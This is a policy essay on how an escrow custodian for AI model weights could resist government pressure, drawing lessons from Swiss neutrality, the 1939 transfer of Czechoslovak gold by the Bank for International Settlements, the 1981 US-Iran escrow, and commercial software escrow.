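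On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters and every canton rejected the initiative. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the government could continue to decide on sanctions case by case, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026). The People's Party accepted the result and had no immediate plans for another attempt, but one of its lawmakers said the party would need to act again if the government adopted tougher sanctions.

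A yes vote would have made Switzerland's behaviour in a war easier to predict, but it would not have reduced pressure on Switzerland, such as an American tariff. Popular votes could affect a custodian more directly, because opponents could collect signatures for an initiative to close it. A decision on whether to release the weights could not wait for a vote, so the custodian's founding agreement would have to specify who makes it.

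### The 39% tariff

On 31 July 2025 President Trump set a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, compared with 15% on EU goods. Swiss negotiators had thought they were close to a deal at about 10%. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, flew to Washington before the tariff took effect on 7 August, but went home without seeing Trump.

Switzerland did not retaliate. It had abolished its own tariffs on industrial goods the year before, so it had little to offer for a lower rate. Swiss business leaders visited Trump in early November with gifts including a gold bar and a Rolex desk clock. On 14 November, 99 days after the tariff began, the two governments announced a framework deal that cut the rate to 15%. Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States, and Switzerland would lower duties on some American farm and fish products.

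That dispute was about trade, but the United States could use tariffs to put pressure on a custodian in the same way. For every $10 billion of exports affected, a tariff increase of 24 percentage points adds $2.4 billion a year in duty. No beneficiary state would pay Switzerland close to that much for storing the weights. If Washington threatened a tariff to stop a release, a Swiss minister with the power to block the release would have to weigh Swiss exporters against, say, hospitals in Spain that need the weights, and few governments would put the hospitals first.

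A court would probably rule too late to help. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's country-by-country tariffs did not authorise any tariffs. The ruling came more than six months after the Swiss tariff took effect, and after Switzerland had made its concessions. A deposited model could lose its lead over the free alternatives in that time.

### The American chip rule

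Washington had a second tool, export controls, that could have restricted a Swiss vault before it opened. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. The rule placed almost no limits on exports to 18 allies and partners, including France, Germany and Italy. It put Switzerland in a middle group of countries and capped most imports at roughly 50,000 chips per country over about three years.

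Neutrality doesn't seem to explain this treatment. Ireland is also neutral and was among the 18, whereas Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle group with Switzerland. Swiss officials could do little except lobby. The rule never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule for reasons unrelated to Swiss objections.

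The cap would have allowed about 13 services of 3,700 chips each, so a custodian could have stayed within it, but would have had to share the allowance with every Swiss university and company that wanted chips. The larger problem was that the rule also required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exemptions for companies based in the favoured countries. An American developer might have been able to send its weights to a French company without a licence, but not to a Swiss custodian.

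Switzerland was not one of the five countries covered by the November 2026 chip rule. But the United States can move a host country from one category to another within months, even if the host has done nothing to cause it. So the deposit agreement should include export permission for the vault's chips and spare parts as well as for the weights, and the custodian should keep enough spares to run the vault for a year without new deliveries.

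### A Swiss custodian or a vault on Swiss soil

Much of this pressure works only if the Swiss government can stop a release. Switzerland could be the custodian, or someone else could keep the weights there.

If the Swiss state is the custodian, a foreign government knows whom to threaten. The weights would also be state property, so they would come closest to falling under the ban on supplying war goods from state stocks. This arrangement makes the most direct use of Swiss police and expertise but offers the least protection from a tariff.

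Ministers would have less direct control over a private company's vault, but they could still intervene. In December 2019, the Swiss government withdrew the general export licences of Crypto AG's two successor companies, when it already knew that journalists were investigating Crypto AG. In June 2020 it suspended decisions on individual export applications until 30 December. Police also seized almost 400 of the companies' devices.

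The GPDel thought the suspension probably breached the government's duty of good faith, because the government had no legal reason to refuse the exports. The Federal Council defended its handling of the licences, citing serious doubts about the companies' internal controls. Either way, the episode shows that Swiss authorities can hold up a private company's deliveries for six months while they disagree about the law. If Swiss export controls covered model weights, a commercial vault could face the same delay.

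An international body with its own legal immunity would be better protected. According to the Swiss FDFA's *International law*, such privileges rest on custom, treaties and Switzerland's Host State Act. Typically, police cannot enter the organisation's premises without permission and courts cannot seize its property. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel has such protections. If a body like this held the weights, the Swiss government could truthfully tell Washington that it had no legal power to prevent a release.

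The US government might not accept that answer, and could demand that Switzerland end the host-state agreement. A two-year notice period would help, since every model in the vault would be out of date before the period ended. But Switzerland would still control the border, the electricity supply and foreign employees' residence permits. The custodian would need its own power supply and a second copy or key outside Switzerland in case the Swiss government stopped cooperating.

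The BioHub falls between the second-best option and the best one. Swiss government employees hold the samples, but countries sign their agreements with WHO. Russia had signed by May 2023, more than a year after it stopped treating Switzerland as neutral. However, it may have signed before the invasion, and none of the shipments listed by May 2023 went to or from Russia. Even so, a state that distrusts Switzerland might accept a vault there if an international body made the decisions.

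### Singapore and the Gulf states

Singapore would probably fare about the same. Like Switzerland, it has a capable government and good relations with rival powers, and it imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022 without a UN mandate. Its position on hardware is weaker, because the November 2026 rule requires licences for exporting advanced chips there.

The United Arab Emirates did not join the sanctions and has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, so Moscow might trust it more than Switzerland. It is also building data centres far larger than Alps, but they depend on American chips, and a small ruling circle could reverse a custodian's decision with few domestic checks. The Gulf is also physically more dangerous. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck data centres there during hostilities in 2026 because the computers supported one side's military operations, and that the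 outages spread to banks and transport in uninvolved neighbouring countries. For American weights, neither place looks safer than Switzerland.

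## The Bank for International Settlements and the Czechoslovak gold of 1939

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel already has the kind of legal immunity that a custodian in Switzerland would need. Central banks are its owners and main customers, and it holds money and gold for them. In March 1939, days after German troops entered Prague, the BIS carried out an order to move 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank. The authorized officials had signed the order, but they were no longer free to refuse.

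### A bank for central banks

Governments founded the BIS in 1930 to collect and distribute the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. Those payments ended within two years, and the bank turned to serving central banks by holding their gold, settling payments between them and giving their governors a place to meet. According to the BIS's own history, its owners are now 63 central banks, whose countries produce about 95% of world output.

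Someone designing a weight custodian might start with the Bank for International Settlements because its staff are specialists rather than diplomats, and its founding charter protects its assets and its customers' deposits from seizure, in peace and in war. In 2010 Switzerland's highest court turned away bondholders who wanted to seize money that Argentina's central bank kept at the bank.

Central banks of countries at war with each other, including those of Britain and Germany, also remained members of the BIS, though its board stopped meeting after June 1939. In 1942 the Reichsbank was content for an American, Thomas McKittrick, to stay on as president. Both sides wanted somewhere to talk after the war.

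But staying open to both sides compromised the bank. In December 1939 it promised to avoid business that helped one side against the other. Yet it sold the Reichsbank about 3.5 tonnes of gold between January 1940 and January 1941, according to the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997). It also accepted 13.5 tonnes from the Reichsbank during the war. The Germans had looted 3.7 tonnes of this from the Belgian and Dutch central banks and melted it down to hide its origin. The BIS returned the looted gold in 1948. By then it had narrowly escaped abolition, which an Allied conference had called for in 1944 and European central bankers had lobbied for years to prevent.

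### The order of 18 March 1939

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later the National Bank of Czechoslovakia asked the BIS to transfer the gold in its BIS account in London to the Reichsbank. *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (Michálek, 2017) names the signatories of the request as František Peroutka, the general director, and Josef Malík, who ran the foreign currency department. Malík later escaped to Paris. In October, six months after the gold was transferred, he wrote to the president of the BIS that both men had acted under pressure, and the president acknowledged his letter.

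The BIS stored this gold in numbered accounts at the Bank of England. The best source on the transfer is a history of the war years that the Bank wrote in 1950 and put online only in 2013, according to The Telegraph's *Never mind the Czech gold the Nazis stole* (2013). On 21 March, the BIS asked the Bank's chief cashier to move about £5.6 million of gold from its No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. The Bank was "fairly sure" that No. 2 belonged to the Czechoslovaks and believed, with less certainty, that No. 17 was the Reichsbank's. It considered the ownership none of its business and moved the gold the same day, then a small further amount on 22 March.

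The governor of the Bank of France telephoned Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, with two proposals. They could urge their finance ministries to protest jointly to the president of the BIS, and they could ask him themselves to move no Czechoslovak assets before the next board meeting. Norman told colleagues on 22 March that he had declined both. He thought it "wrong and dangerous" for the future of the BIS to put political pressure on its president.

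The French proposals came in time, because the gold had so far only moved between two accounts at the same bank. The BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997) lists what happened next. On 23 and 24 March the Reichsbank gave the BIS 17.2 tonnes of gold in London and received the same amount in Amsterdam and Brussels. The Dutch and Belgian central banks supplied nearly all the continental gold and took London gold in exchange. By 3 April, 14 tonnes had left Amsterdam and Brussels for Berlin. The Reichsbank sold the rest of its London gold on the market, emptying its account by the end of March. If the president had agreed on 22 March to freeze the account, he could have saved almost all the gold.

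### The gold in the Czechoslovak bank's own name

The National Bank of Czechoslovakia also had gold in its own name at the Bank of England. Historians usually put the amount at almost 27 tonnes. The occupiers made the National Bank order the transfer of this gold too, but they never got it.

Before either order arrived, Sir John Simon, the British finance minister, had asked the Bank of England to make no "exceptional transfers" of Czechoslovak gold without consulting the government. He told Parliament this on 16 March, according to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament then quickly passed a law forbidding British banks to hand over Czechoslovak gold and credits. Time's *Foreign News* attributed this partly to concern for British creditors, because British owners of Austrian bonds had struggled to get paid after the Bank surrendered Austrian gold a year earlier.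 Only the Treasury could release the blocked assets. A minister later said it had done so only to help refugees and to settle trade debts from before the occupation, according to Hansard.

The same owner lost one store of gold in London and kept the other because the accounts were in different names. On 5 June Simon told the House of Commons that treaties of 1930 and 1936 barred the government from stopping the Bank of England when it followed the BIS's instructions.

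### How the figures fit together

Accounts of the affair mention £5.6 million, £6 million, 23 tonnes and 45 tonnes. The first three figures refer to the same gold. At the London price of about £7.40 a troy ounce, 23.1 tonnes was worth about £5.5 million, and the 17.2 tonnes that the Reichsbank exchanged was worth about £4.1 million. The latter value fits the Bank of England's statement that about £4 million went to the Belgian and Dutch central banks. The £6 million figure comes from an American telegram of June 1939 and is probably rounded.

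According to Michálek, Czechoslovakia lost at least 45 tonnes of gold in total to Germany in 1939 and 1940. The main items in its post-war claim add up to 43.8 tonnes.

| Gold that Germany took | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| The BIS account in London | 23.1 |
| Gold in Switzerland and Brussels, demanded as backing for banknotes in the annexed Sudetenland | 13.3 |
| Gold coins from the National Bank | 6.4 |
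| Gold managed by the Škoda and Zbrojovka companies | 1.0 |

### The case for obeying and the case against

Norman's defenders reasonably argue that a custodian is useful because its customers can predict what it will do. If it refuses orders whenever it dislikes the politics behind them, every depositor has to worry about its opinions. Seventeen governments, including the British and French, had also promised by treaty to leave the BIS alone. The Bank of England's directors wanted the BIS to survive so that it could help with postwar reconstruction, and it did survive.

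According to the BIS's own history, the duress became apparent only later. This is hard to accept, because Simon had foreseen the demand a day after the invasion and the French governor objected within a week. Anyone who had read a newspaper in March could have guessed at the duress that Malík's letter confirmed.

Norman was also not fully frank with his own government. When Simon asked him on 26 May whether the Bank still held the Czechoslovak gold, he replied that the Bank didn't know whether gold it held for the BIS belonged to the BIS or to its customers. Hansard (1939) records that Simon passed this on to the Commons on 5 June. The answer may have been literally true, but the Bank had been fairly sure whose gold it was moving. Norman sat on the BIS board, which another director of the Bank chaired.

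Critics at the time also blamed the government. In July Lord Strabolgi asked in the House of Lords why the British directors of the BIS had not supported the French ones (Hansard, 1939). The Spectator (1939) pointed out in August that Simon had asked private firms to refrain from legal gold dealings but was very reluctant to ask the same of Norman. *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp* (Roufos, 2024) cites the American telegram, which reported that British officials had assured German negotiators they would not object to the transfer. If so, the treaties were partly an excuse. But the telegram is second-hand evidence, and Roufos gets the finance minister's name wrong, so his account needs some care.

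The treaties were less binding once Britain was at war. In September the Treasury told the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS order likely to help the enemy, and to consult the Treasury before carrying out any other. Norman protested that this contradicted what the government had said about the BIS's immunity only three months earlier. He was right, and a weight custodian should expect a similar reversal from any government that feels sufficiently threatened.

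Obeying valid orders is a good rule for ordinary business, but this order would have emptied an account to benefit an army that had occupied the owner's capital three days earlier. The BIS could have waited for its next board meeting without taking a political side.

### Who speaks for an occupied state

A beneficiary state of a weight escrow could also lose control of its own officials. An occupier or coup leaders could make a minister request a release and then collect the model themselves. They could also make him give up the country's rights under the agreement.

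A custodian could not undo a mistaken handover of model weights. Czechoslovakia eventually recovered some of its gold through a commission that the United States, Britain and France set up after the war. It received 6.1 tonnes in 1948, but the United States held up another 18.4 tonnes while demanding compensation for American property that Czechoslovakia had nationalised. Czechoslovakia got this gold back only in 1982 (Michálek, 2019, *The American Congress and Czechoslovak Monetary Gold, 1980–1981*). The gold had at least gained value, from about $98 million in June 1974 to $428 million in September 1980. Model weights that an occupier has copied cannot be taken back, and after 43 years they would be worthless.

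The deposit agreement should therefore name the people who can request a release, and at least one of them should live abroad, for example as an ambassador. Each could also have a code word for telling the custodian to stop, to be used in an order that otherwise looks normal. If foreign troops held the capital, the custodian would send nothing to new recipients until a body named in the agreement had decided who represented the state. A country under attack might need its model more than ever, so the custodian should keep serving data centres it had approved before the invasion, provided they were outside occupied territory.

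One of the BIS's customers is a recent example of such a body. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze the Afghan central bank's reserves in New York. In September 2022 it moved $3.5 billion of them to a new foundation in Geneva, which keeps its account at the BIS. The foundation's first trustees were two Afghan economists, an American official and a Swiss official. The BIS said that it would only carry out the trustees' instructions and would take no part in their decisions, so it does not have to judge who speaks for Afghanistan. The United States could impose this arrangement because it already controlled the money, but the parties to a weight escrow would have to choose their trustees before anything went wrong.

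### Looking behind an instruction

A custodian that never questions an order is also easy to rob. In 2016 hackers inside the computer network of Bangladesh's central bank used valid credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders for almost $1 billion. The New York bank paid five before it stopped the rest, and $81 million disappeared in the Philippines.

But a custodian that questions every order could be too slow to help in a cutoff. It would also let the depositor's government easily obstruct a release by claiming that the beneficiary's minister was acting under duress and demanding an investigation.

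One compromise is to delay only what Simon called "exceptional transfers". If the usual people ask the custodian to send a model to a data centre it has already approved, it should check that the agreed conditions for release are met and act immediately. An order is exceptional if it names a new recipient, gives up the beneficiary's rights, or arrives just after a violent change of government. The custodian should then contact each signatory through a separate channel and tell the other parties. A 72-hour pause would be long enough for this. After that, the custodian would have to comply unless the body named in the agreement had told it to stop.

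The time limit has to be firm, so that checks neither run past it nor get cut short. On 1 June 1939 the Bank of England received another BIS order, for about £860,000 of gold that the Reichsbank had sent to London. It consulted Simon, who wanted a legal opinion. The BIS complained that the delay would disrupt payments due the next day, and the Bank went ahead without the opinion. The government's lawyers later approved, but checks are useless if a custodian drops them when a customer is in a hurry.

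### Storing the weights with someone else

The two custodians of the Czechoslovak gold each had a reason not to ask questions, because the BIS had an order from its customer and the Bank of England had one from the BIS. Only the Bank of England was within reach of a government that might have stopped the transfer, and the British government said it had no power to find out whose gold the BIS was holding.

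A weight custodian could easily end up in the same position. An international body with no data centre of its own might rent space from a cloud company, which would see only a numbered customer and an encrypted file. This secrecy helps against thieves, but it also means the company would notice nothing odd about an order to send the file to an occupier and would have no reason to warn anyone.

For an access escrow, the greater danger is usually that a government forbids the company to release the file. In 1939 the BIS's immunity hurt the Czechoslovaks because it stopped the British government, which might have protected them, from intervening. The same immunity would help a European state that wanted to stop the US Commerce Department from intervening. But it would have to cover the company that stores the weights as well as the custodian, and a US cloud provider is unlikely to risk prosecution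 by relying on a treaty between other parties.

This is another reason for the custodian to own its machines. If it has to use someone else's building, it should store only an encrypted copy there and keep the key in another country. The beneficiary states should know where every copy is and who can order it to be moved. The company running the building should be able to contact those states directly to report an unusual order without having to judge it.

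### Russia's suspension and the mBridge project

The modern BIS pays more attention to politics than Norman did. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings. It said it would follow sanctions where they applied and would not help anyone get around them.

That decision put the BIS on the same side as the United States, the European Union and Switzerland. The bank would find it much harder to act if they disagreed with one another, as the United States and Europe did over access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. It does much of its business in dollars and euros and needs commercial banks to handle them. The United States could therefore do it serious harm without entering its building or seizing its assets.

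The bank's departure from mBridge in 2024 is harder to interpret. mBridge lets central banks pay each other directly in digital versions of their currencies, without dollars or Western banks. The BIS developed it with China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia joined in June 2024. On 31 October the BIS's general manager, Agustín Carstens, announced that the bank was leaving. He said that the project was mature enough for its partners to continue alone, and that the decision was not political or an admission of failure. He also stressed that the BIS could not work with countries under sanctions.

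The first explanation is plausible, because the project had produced a working early version that summer. But a week before the announcement, Vladimir Putin had hosted a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, where he promoted alternatives to dollar payments. Some Western officials feared that Russia would use mBridge to avoid sanctions. This probably affected at least the timing.

The partners kept the software and carried on. If a weight custodian left in the same way, the beneficiary states might have nothing, because the custodian would hold the only copy they were entitled to. Its agreement should require it to give a year's notice and keep doing its job until a successor has tested the deposit.

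### Whether the BIS could look after AI weights

The BIS has staff who understand secure payments, encryption and how to verify orders. Its Innovation Hub, created in 2019, builds experimental software with central banks. The hub's Project Leap used a link between the French and German central banks to test encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Other hub projects have used machine learning to detect money laundering and language models to analyse company reports. BIS researchers have also adapted small language models to process central-bank documents.

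None of this is close to running a frontier model. The bank would have to hire almost all the staff needed to load and check a deposit, and it would need AI chips and a secure place to keep them. Its experience with gold helps less than it might seem, because other institutions held the metal in their vaults.

The BIS has the advantage that the American and Chinese central banks are both members. But central banks have no authority over AI exports, so the chair of the US Federal Reserve could not license a deposit of Anthropic's weights or promise that the Commerce Department would allow their release. Governments would have to negotiate a separate treaty, and by then they might prefer to create a new body with the BIS's legal protections and a staff of AI engineers.

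The BIS would be much better suited to holding one share of a key. It would need a secure device, a few trained staff and strict rules for checking orders, all of which are close to its normal work. A threat from Washington to the bank's dollar business would then endanger only one share. The bank could also hold money that a developer had pledged to forfeit if it failed to deliver new versions on time.

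## Algeria's central bank as escrow agent between the United States and Iran in 1981

In January 1981 Iran freed 52 American hostages and the United States released nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets, although the two governments had no diplomatic relations and negotiated only through Algeria. Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent, and the Bank of England held the money. The main exchange took less than a day. The case shows that enemies can agree on a custodian and that the custodian can carry out the exchange, at least when both sides want the deal to go through.

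### Why neither side would go first

Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets under American control, including gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and deposits in American banks at home and abroad. Bank of America alone held $1.8 billion, according to Time's *Hostage Breakthrough*.

If Carter had paid first, Iran could have kept the hostages and asked for more. Iran, in turn, might not have received its money if it had freed them first. American banks wanted Iran's deposits to cover their loans to the country, and American companies had obtained court orders against Iranian property, so the money could have stayed in the United States for years even if Carter had wanted to release it. Ronald Reagan would replace Carter at noon on 20 January, and Iran had no agreement with Reagan.

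### How the exchange worked

Algeria issued the terms in its own name on 19 January 1981, and the United States and Iran accepted them separately. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) committed the United States to moving Iranian assets into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, held at a central bank that both sides accepted. President Carter's order, published by the Office of the Federal Register, "licensed, authorized, directed, and compelled" the New York Fed to make the transfer. A developer depositing model weights would need at least a government licence to transfer them.

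Once Algeria's government certified that the hostages had safely left Iran, its central bank had to tell the Bank of England to pay out immediately. The hostages took off from Tehran minutes after Reagan was sworn in, and the Bank of England made the transfers the same day. Algeria's central bank had no discretion, because its escrow agreement with the US government, the New York Fed and Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, allowed it to give only the instructions that the other documents already specified.

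Either government could withdraw from the agreement on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified the hostages' departure. The money went back to the United States if Iran withdrew. If the United States withdrew, Iran still had 72 hours to free the hostages and collect the money, so Washington could not take it back while the hostages were on their way to the airport. A weight escrow could copy this clause by letting the depositor leave after, say, six months' notice, but a cutoff during those six months would still trigger a release of the weights.

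The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague hears disputes arising from the agreement. Its *Interlocutory Award* (1986) describes how the parties divided the $7.955 billion.

| Sum | Where it went | Who controlled it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.667 billion | New York Fed (Dollar Account No. 1) | The New York Fed | Repaying loans that groups of banks, including American ones, had made to Iran |
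| $1.418 billion | Bank of England (Dollar Account No. 2) | Algeria's central bank | Other debts to American banks and disputed interest |
| $2.870 billion | Bank Markazi | Iran | Free use |

Iran therefore got only 36% of the money to spend at once. Most of the rest paid off its debts.

### The money left over in New York

The New York Fed repaid the group loans and had a little over $4 million left. Then more money came back, because Iran had already paid some of the non-American lenders. With interest, the balance reached $485 million by March 1986.

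The signed documents did not say who should get any surplus. An American draft would have moved it to the London account, and anything left in that account was due to go to Iran, but Iran rejected the draft for other reasons. That rejection probably contributed to a delay on 19 January, which officials in Tehran blamed on papers connected with the escrow account, as Stars and Stripes (1981) reported. The US Treasury ordered the New York Fed to send any surplus to London anyway, then reversed the order ten days later.

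Iran took the dispute to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in October 1982. The United States acknowledged that Iran had an interest in the money but argued that only new negotiations could settle what to do with it. In 1986 the tribunal found that the United States had to return the surplus to meet its obligations. The United States sent back $454 million in May 1987, a week after a further order, according to an Iranian news agency report carried in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

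Only the money that had gone back under American control got stuck. It was put there under a contract between Algeria's central bank, the Bank of England and the New York Fed, and Iran was not a party to that contract. The London account was also better drafted, so location may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a beneficiary state should be a party to every contract that governs its copy of the weights, including the one with the company that stores them.

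### The security account in the Netherlands

American companies still had claims against Iran, and the tribunal needed money to pay the winners. As Iranian deposits arrived from American banks' domestic branches, half went to Iran and half to a security account, until the account held $1 billion. Whenever it fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up. Once the tribunal's president had certified that every award against Iran was paid, Iran would receive whatever remained in the account.

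The parties needed a bank to hold this account for many years and chose the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, a subsidiary managed by the Dutch central bank. A US-Dutch agreement in the Tractatenblad (1981), the Dutch treaty series, gave both banks immunity from lawsuits over this work and barred them from investing the money in the United States or Iran. The account was again in the name of Algeria's central bank.

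The escrow arrangement outlasted the political conditions that produced it. Algeria's army cancelled an election in 1992, and a civil war followed. In March 1993 Algeria broke off relations with Iran, accusing it of supporting the rebels, and did not restore them until 2000. Yet Algeria's central bank remained the escrow agent, and in 1996 the United States and Iran used the arrangement again when they agreed to move the last of the London money into the security account (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996). An agent that only passes on agreed instructions can apparently keep its role even when its government breaks off relations with one of the parties.

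Iran had promised to top up the account but stopped in November 1992, and the United States took the matter to the tribunal. In December 2000 the tribunal found Iran in breach and said it expected Iran to comply, but it had no way to make Iran pay. If a developer stopped sending new versions of a model, a weight custodian would likewise have no way to make the developer resume.

The United States had asked the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal for a more practical remedy, under which it would pay any money it owed Iran into the account instead whenever the balance was too low. Beneficiary states could similarly pay their licence fees for the current model into escrow whenever a new version was late. This would put pressure on a reluctant developer but would have little effect on a government that had forbidden the delivery.

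### Why Algeria gave the orders and London held the money

Iran chose Algeria as its go-between. Algeria had won its independence in a revolutionary war, had brokered a border agreement between Iran and Iraq in 1975, and already represented Iran's interests in Washington. It earned the United States' trust through months of careful work. Algeria's central bank governor was one of three envoys who took Iran's response to Washington in November 1980, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Envoys to present hostage terms*, so the future escrow agent helped work out the terms. The State Department described Algeria as an intermediary and not a mediator, and this modest role probably made Algeria easier for both sides to accept.

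London could receive billions of dollars, gold and securities overnight, which no financial centre in Algeria could do. Many of the American bank branches holding Iranian deposits were also already in London. Iran had some reason to trust the Bank of England too, which, according to Time, had "loudly protested" the freeze. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the British finance minister, told Parliament on 22 January that the Bank's "readiness and ability" had been much appreciated (Hansard, 1981). He also mentioned a gold swap between the British and American treasuries, which presumably avoided shipping Iran's gold across the Atlantic.

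Moving the assets to London also took them outside US jurisdiction, as the tribunal noted, so an American court could no longer block their transfer. Neither custodian could easily take the money for itself, because the Bank of England held the assets but only Algeria could order a payment. The Bank had also followed an intermediary's orders when it moved the Czechoslovak gold in 1939, but in 1981 everyone knew who owned the assets and what would release them.

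The drawback of splitting the work is that either party can block a release by doing nothing. That hardly mattered here because the exchange took a day and Britain, Algeria, Iran and the United States all wanted it.

### The Iranian money in Qatar

The United States and Iran tried another exchange in 2023, but it went less well for Iran. Each side freed five prisoners, and the United States let about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to banks in Qatar. Iran could use the money only for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, under the US Treasury's supervision. The money arrived and the prisoners left on 18 September, less than three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel.

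On 12 October, American news organisations reported that Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo had told Democrats in Congress that the money would not leave the account soon, and that the United States and Qatar had quietly agreed to withhold it. In public, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said only that Iran had spent none of it and that the United States kept the right to freeze it. Iran's UN mission replied that the United States could not go back on the agreement. Qatar's prime minister said his country honoured its agreements, but did not confirm that Iran could use the account.

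No government appears to have confirmed a payment since. The money became a bargaining chip again after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. A memorandum in June declared the war over and opened 60 days of nuclear talks, according to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). On 29 June Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced that Qatar would release $6 billion of the $12 billion it held. US officials said no frozen assets had been released, according to Business Standard's *Qatar to release $6 bn in frozen assets amid US talks* (2026). Pezeshkian may have claimed less than the headlines suggested, because *Iran says $6B of its funds in Qatar 'should be released'* (Abushamala, 2026) quotes him as saying only that the money "should" be released.

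In October Qatar and Pakistan proposed giving Iran interest on its assets in return for nuclear inspections. *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran* (Weiss, 2026) put the interest at about $6 billion, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant described it as interest on $6 billion. Kommersant's version is more plausible, since $6 billion at 5% a year earns only about $900 million in three years.

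By early November the United States and Iran were again arguing about who should go first. Adevărul's *Qatarul dorește să deblocheze active iraniene* describes a Qatari plan in which the United States would lift its sanctions and Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The plan would cut the gap between the two steps from seven days to two. Vedomosti's *США могут разморозить до $9 млрд иранских активов в рамках сделки* (2026) cites a 10 November Al Arabiya report that Washington was considering releasing up to $9 billion in frozen Iranian assets. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said the day before that a settlement was not close.

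Qatar was the trusted mediator and also held the money, and it relies on the United States for its defence. But Algeria might have done no better under Qatar's terms. In 1981 a single order gave Iran control of $2.87 billion, and no later crisis could reverse it. Every purchase from the Qatar account needed American cooperation, so the United States could stop the payments once its prisoners were back and Iran had nothing left to withhold.

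A custodian's handover of a file of weights is like the 1981 payment, while running the model as a service is closer to the Qatar account, because someone can stop the service at any time. Depositors are most likely to accept the service arrangement, but this is a serious weakness in it. Keeping a second, sealed copy of the weights for the beneficiary to receive if the service stopped would reduce the weakness, though depositors would find that much harder to agree to.

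### Applying the 1981 design to weights

The division of work between Algeria and London suggests that the party trusted to order a release needs very little technical skill. A small state, or an international body with a few lawyers and a secure line, could give the order while a separate computing centre stored and tested the models. The computing centre would have to be outside the depositor's jurisdiction, as London was. The trusted party would still depend on other people's tests, and experts might disagree about whether a model was genuine, whereas the Bank of England could confirm a sum of dollars in minutes and everyone would believe it.

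Algeria also had an unusually easy fact to certify. A cutoff of access to a model is harder to define, but the custodian could make one observable by keeping ordinary customer accounts in each beneficiary state and sending the model a simple question from each account every hour. If nearly all the accounts got no answer for 72 hours, the trusted party would certify a cutoff. Under this test, it would have certified one on 15 June 2026, about two weeks before Fable 5 came back. The test would not have helped ENISA, which had no account to test, and a government could get around it by slowing the service instead of stopping it.

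The most important difference is that the US government wanted the 1981 release. Carter ordered reluctant banks to hand over the money because it would bring the hostages home, whereas an American president would probably try to stop a release of weights. Reagan never asked the Bank of England to hold back the money after the hostages had left, so we don't know what it would have done.

Some evidence suggests that the United States will keep an agreement even after it has what it wants. On 22 January Algeria asked whether the new administration would carry out the 1981 agreement, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*. Iran's deposits in American banks' domestic branches had not yet moved, and companies were suing to keep them in the country. Reagan's government defended the agreement, the Supreme Court upheld it in July, and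 the money went out that summer. This is encouraging, but part of the money went to the security account that paid American claimants, so Washington still had a reason to cooperate.

A state that wants weights rarely has anything as valuable to withhold as Iran had, and it would need the custodian's protection for years. But the exchange of weights for money would resemble the 1981 exchange. A developer will not want to hand over a model before being paid, and the beneficiary states will not want to pay before they know the model is genuine. The two sides could put the money and the weights in separate escrow accounts, and have a trusted party complete both transfers when the model passes its tests. This would take days and depend on one event, and both sides would want it to succeed.

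## Commercial escrow agents as holders of AI weights

Private companies already routinely carry out conditional exchanges of this kind. A software escrow agent keeps a copy of a developer's source code and hands it to a customer if the developer goes bankrupt or abandons the product. At least two agents now sell a version for AI. Their contracts and tests would give a weight custodian a useful start, but the agents designed them mainly for developers that fail, and a healthy developer whose government forbids it to deliver is a harder case.

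### The three-party contract

Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide by one of the main escrow agents, describes a contract between the developer, the customer and the agent. The developer deposits its source code and whatever else a stranger would need to build a working product from it, such as build instructions, passwords and a list of outside components. An automatic link to the developer's code repository can update the deposit every day. The agent tests the deposit and releases it when an event named in the contract occurs. The customer may then use the code to keep its system running, but may not sell it.

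The usual release events are insolvency, the end of support, a serious breach that the developer fails to fix in time, a change of ownership that leaves the customer less protected, and a failure to keep the deposit up to date. A government order is not on the list. A customer cut off in June 2026 could have claimed a breach, but contracts commonly excuse a company that stops because the law requires it to. A weight escrow would therefore have to name government orders explicitly as a release event. It should also keep the rule about outdated deposits, so that a developer who delivers new versions late risks triggering a release.

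If the developer objects to a release, Escode's guide provides for dispute resolution, including technical arbitration. A bankrupt developer has little reason to object, but one facing criminal penalties at home would contest every request, and the deposit could lose most of its value during a few months of arbitration. The agent would therefore have to release the weights first and let the parties argue about compensation afterwards. Depositors would accept that only if the evidence of a cutoff were very hard to dispute.

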